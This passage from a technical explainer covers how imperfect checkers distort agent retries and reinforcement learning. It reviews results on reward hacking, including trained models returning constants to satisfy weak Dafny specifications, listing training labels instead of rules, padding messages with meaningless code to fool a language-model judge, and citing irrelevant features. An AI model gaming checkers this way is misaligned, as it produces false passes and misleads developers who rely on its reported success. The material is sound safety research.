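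*Odds Law* (2026) puts the same calculation in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by the rate at which the checker accepts right attempts, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the test with inserted faults, Sauron accepted 98% of clean runs and 3% of faulty ones, so a pass would multiply the odds by about 33. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas accepted 45% of reference solutions and at most 11% of truncated or corrupted ones, which gives a factor of about 4. At those rates, the share of passes that are right would be:

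| Checker's error rates | Agent is right on half of attempts | Agent is right on 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 25% |
| Veritas | 80% | 4% |

The table doesn't show which system is better, because the tasks were different. The researchers also made the errors deliberately, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a false pass does. If a true pass is worth 1 and a false pass does harm *c*, retrying is worthwhile only when *s* is greater than *c* × *f*. This condition holds when *c* is below 2.5 on the easier task and below 0.05 on the harder one.

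For a single task of known difficulty, further attempts therefore either always help or always hurt. Across a mixture of tasks, the best number of attempts is often somewhere between one and unlimited, because the easy tasks pass early and later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number for short programming problems was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. They also found that a larger share of weaker models' passes were false. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. The models they tested are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong work.

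### Checking the same answer again

Repeating the check on one answer is different from trying new answers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, by Chien-Ping Lu, considers a checker that makes random choices and accepts any given answer with probability either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. If it checks the same answer an odd number of times *N*, independently, and the majority decides, the chance that the vote goes against the checker's usual verdict is at most

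e^(−*N*/18).

This is about 1% for *N* = 83. Requiring a majority matters, because accepting an answer that passes any one of the checks raises the chance of accepting a wrong one. If a wrong answer passes a single check with probability 1/4, it passes a majority of three checks 16% of the time, but at least one of them 58% of the time. An agent that submits three different wrong answers, each with the same 1/4 chance of passing, also has a 58% chance of getting at least one accepted.

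The bound does not show whether the checker's usual verdict is right. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, repeating the check makes acceptance almost certain. A deterministic checker makes the same mistake every time, so Lean's faulty kernel would have accepted the false Collatz proof however many times it was run.

Model judges make both random and systematic mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran the judge for another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, twice on the same inputs, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Repeating the judgment could help with the changing verdicts, but it won't help with the rejected paraphrases if the judge rejects them consistently.

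Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they share mistakes, as judges built on the same model are likely to do. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. If the judges had made independent mistakes and each had been fooled half the time, only about 14% of the wrong answers would have fooled that many.

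Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a judge accepts each right answer with probability 0.9 and each plausible wrong answer with probability 0.6. Plausible answers make up 30% of the wrong ones, and the judge never accepts the rest. A single judgment then accepts 90% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones. A majority vote over very many judgments accepts nearly all the right answers, but also nearly 30% of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 83% to 77%.

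This happens whenever voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions. A second check is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes if it uses different evidence, such as a database comparison used alongside a judge that reads the log.

### Feedback from an exact checker

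If the checker makes no mistakes, retrying is safe, and feedback can make it much faster. Lu tested this on small logic programs with eight yes-or-no inputs and seven operators, each either AND, OR or XOR, giving 2,187 possible programs. The repair agent was an ordinary search procedure, not a language model. The checker tried each candidate program on all 256 input combinations and returned the first one on which it failed, if any.

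Without feedback, the agent tried the programs one by one and needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. With feedback, it needed 10.4 calls, because it skipped every program that would fail on a combination the checker had already returned. The agent had to test the skipped programs itself to rule them out, so the total computation didn't fall by the same factor.

Feedback did not change which tasks the agent could solve. With or without it, the agent eventually found the right program for all 2,187 tasks. When the agent was allowed to change only the four operators next to the inputs, it could solve 81 tasks, and no search strategy could solve more. Feedback also caused no false passes, because the checker accepted no wrong programs. If the checker had accepted some, feedback could have led the agent to those faster too.

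## Training an agent on a criterion with gaps

Retrying until an attempt passes does not change the agent. But if developers train the agent on the results, each false pass also makes similar false passes more likely.

### What a pass-or-fail reward teaches

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task and a checker gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The average reward is the pass rate. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the pass rate doesn't distinguish correct answers from false passes.

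A common method, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, two are false passes and four fail. The average reward is 0.5, and all four passes exceed it by the same amount, so the update reinforces them equally. If all eight attempts pass, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task.

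Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer. If *p* is the pass rate and *q* is the share of passes that are false, the true success rate is *p*(1 − *q*). If training raises *p* from 50% to 80% but also raises *q* from 20% to 60%, the true success rate falls from 40% to 32%.

Whether this happens can depend on the share of passes that are false when training starts. Moya and colleagues varied this share in a small simulated task. When it was 10%, the pass rate and true success rose together. At 30%, true success rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

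### When a higher pass rate must mean more success

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy reward can never make the true result worse. They compare policies by their average total reward, and a policy may choose its actions at random. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′).

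Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. This is always true in two uninteresting cases, when the proxy is *trivial* and gives every policy the same score, or when it is *equivalent* to the true reward and ranks all policies in the same order.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans the same rooms every time, this proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one, because the room it ignores is worth no more than either room it counts. But a proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

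Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half the days, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy and halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, every unhackable proxy is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The result also holds when the agent is limited to policies that score close to the best, or to nearly deterministic ones, because the theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities.

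The proof is short for agents that can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Some policy must then be best on both rewards, since otherwise switching from the best policy on the true reward to the best on the proxy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. For the same reason, some policy is worst on both. An agent can get any score in between by mixing these two. Now suppose a third policy matches the 70% mix, which follows the best policy with probability 70%, on the proxy but only the 50% mix on the true reward. The 60% mix has a lower proxy score than the third policy and a higher true reward, so the pair is hackable, contradicting the assumption. Every policy must therefore match the same mix on both rewards, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

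If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, other unhackable proxies usually exist. The original theorem required only that at least two policies on the list behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this isn't enough. Its corrected condition uses a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If the visit counts of the listed policies don't all lie on one straight line, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it.

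A list of two policies shows why the correction matters, because two points always lie on a line. If one policy has a higher true reward than the other, a proxy that also ranks it higher is equivalent to the true reward, a proxy that ties the two is trivial, and a proxy that ranks it lower is hackable.

The theorem for finite lists establishes that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular test suite is one. A language model's outputs are also partly random, and training changes their probabilities gradually, so its situation is closer to that of the first theorem.

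When a consistent checker passes or fails a single answer and the agent can give any mixture of answers, the pass rate ranks policies correctly only if the criterion is both sufficient and necessary. A checker that errs at random can also rank them correctly if it accepts every right answer at one rate and every wrong answer at a lower rate, because the pass rate then rises with the true success rate. A checker misleads training when it consistently favours particular kinds of wrong answer or consistently rejects particular kinds of right one.

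### How a sufficient criterion can mislead training

A sufficient criterion has no false passes, but training on it can still make an agent worse. Suppose the task is to write a script, and the tests check only one folder for it. Policy A always writes a working script but saves it in that folder only 30% of the time. Policy B always uses the right folder, but only 60% of its scripts work, and the tests reject the others. Training on the tests can therefore favor B, which passes twice as often as A, even though A writes a working script every time.

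| | Passes | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30% | 100% |
| Policy B | 60% | 60% |

Moving from A to B doubles the pass rate but lowers true success by 40 percentage points. The harm comes from A's false fails, because training does not reward the agent for preserving that correct work.

The damage is limited, however, because every pass is a true completion. The true success rate therefore can't be below the pass rate, and a pass rate of 100% means a true success rate of 100%. True success can fall by at most the initial rate of false fails minus the gain in the pass rate. Here that is 70 − 30 = 40 points, so B has the lowest true success rate possible for its pass rate.

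If the criterion is instead necessary but not sufficient, the true success rate can't be higher than the pass rate, but it can be zero even if every attempt passes.

### A definition based on correlation

As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the strict definition counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the two policies that prove it. For example, an agent could in principle solve climate change while scoring badly at washing dishes, but it is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

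Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a weaker definition that starts from a *base policy*, such as the model before training. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. In one of their examples, the proxy is the average speed of traffic and the true aim is to shorten journeys. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but an agent that maximizes average speed might block the ramps onto a motorway.

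A strong correlation between passing and being correct at the start of training doesn't prevent this. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct and pass, 10% are wrong but pass, and 50% are wrong and fail. The correlation is about 0.82. Training could still make wrong answers that pass more common, until the model passes every time and is almost always wrong.

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent departs from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy and true rewards are more strongly correlated.

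Developers of language models often use a similar penalty, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's actions have changed. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Their penalty led to better results on the true objective in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model.

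The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, so the method works best if the base policy is already reasonable. The proof requires a value for the strength of the correlation, which someone has to measure or assume.

### Constants, copied labels and meaningless code

Tan trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write verified Dafny programs, without a penalty for departing from the original model. Each of the 618 training tasks had a fixed specification. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if the model had changed the specification or switched off verification.

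The average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan inspected the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that some of the programs had passed without doing the intended work. One task asked how cowbells could be packed, but its postcondition required only that the result be non-negative, so the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. That program gives the right answer, so it is a false pass only if the model was meant to work out the calculation itself. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the reward came from such shortcuts.

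Tan's remedy was to remove bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, faithfulness to the request and how much of the answer they revealed. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. Training on them was much harder, and the reward on held-out tasks reached 0.247 before falling to 0.097. A later version gave the model up to four attempts with the verifier's error messages, which raised the share of tasks it solved from 9.7% to 31.1%. The filter removed most of the apparent progress, and it depended on another model's judgment of the specifications.

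In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) isolated the checker's effect by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, in the same way except for the checker. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The first checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels, so a model could pass by listing them, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

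The second checker renamed the trains and cars before testing the rule, so a rule about red cars still worked but a list of the old names didn't. The researchers used both checkers to score each model's answers, with a maximum reward of 10. For the model trained with the first checker, the two scores began to differ after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by step 500. The gap stayed near zero for the other model.

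Changing the names is an easy fix, but it works only because the names are irrelevant to the task. A rule that identified each train by an exact description of its cars would still pass. Discovering a fault by training on it takes far more compute, since each run used 64 H100 processors for about 48 hours.

A checker that uses a language model can have less predictable gaps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of smartphone tasks in which a program checks exact details and a language model judges free text. An agent trained with an early version of this checker found an exploit in tasks whose only output was a message to the user. It filled its messages with increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them although they contained no useful information.

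Adding a general check of the message's style stopped the exploit in later experiments. The researchers also compared the checker with human labels on 450 runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. But those runs came from agents that had not trained against the checker, so the figure doesn't show how the checker would perform on agents that had.

### Which errors do the most damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares several faulty checkers on a task where the true score can be calculated exactly. In the task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out which features determined each decision.

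The researchers trained a model with about four billion parameters for 150 steps on each reward. Its true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, there were two runs:

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Steps that taught nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| The exact score for rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
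| A language model identifies the features cited | 0.865 | 26 |
| The decision is right, whatever the reasons | 0.714 | 137 |
| The relevant features are cited | 0.692 | 75 |
| The exact score, misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| The cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The worst reward had no penalty for naming irrelevant features, so the model learned to name more of them. One late explanation cited eight features when three settled the decision. In the first of the two runs, this reward ended at 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The reward for a correct decision failed because the model nearly always got the decision right, so every attempt in a group earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

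The checker with a missing rule did no visible harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly. Before training, the researchers had measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 50% for the checker that scored only the decision and 21% for the one that allowed irrelevant features. This test predicted the kind of failure well, and it requires examples with known true scores but no training run.

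It was much worse at predicting the size of the harm. The reward that allowed irrelevant features lowered the true score by 0.218 points compared with the exact reward. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, this reward lowered the score in all ten runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points.

For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend a checker that errs on the strict side. They also mention a study of random errors on school mathematics problems in which wrongly rejecting answers did more harm than wrongly accepting them. Rejecting correct work can do harm even without random errors, as with Policies A and B, so a stricter checker isn't always safer.

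### Adding information about correctness

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect false passes from the training data alone. Suppose two situations have the same checker and the same model, but every answer that passes is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. The rewards and updates are the same in both, so the complete training record is too. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both situations.

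For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer false passes without also reducing correct answers. That includes a penalty for departing from the base policy. The guarantee for such penalties depends on an additional assumption about how the proxy and true rewards are related.

The missing information can come from *audits*, which reveal whether an answer that passed is correct. Moya and colleagues propose a method that adjusts each update to make audited false passes less likely. The method removes any part of this adjustment that would slow the rise in the pass rate, so that probability moves from false passes to correct answers.

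They tested it with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker examined only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct in those two digits and wrong before them, so copying the hint was a false pass. The model began with examples of correct answers, false passes and failures. The results on test prompts were:

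| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Checker only | 2.2% |
| Checker, with an audit of every pass | 97.2% |
| Checker, with an audit of a quarter of passes | 95.2% |

Without audits, 99.4% of the answers passed. Auditing a quarter of the passes was almost as good as auditing all of them. But this task had one obvious kind of false pass, and every audit was correct. If a task has many rare kinds of false pass, a sample may miss some of them. Auditing even a quarter of the passes could be expensive if an expert has to read long programs.

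People can also correct the reward by comparing the agent's behaviour with an alternative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method in which a person chooses the better of two runs, one by the trained agent and one by a reference policy. The method learns a correction to the original reward, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the person rejected. It then retrains the agent and repeats the process.

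On a set of simulated tasks known for reward hacking, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons were generated from the true reward rather than by people, who might overlook a well-disguised false pass. The method also needs a usable reference policy and a new round of training after each correction.
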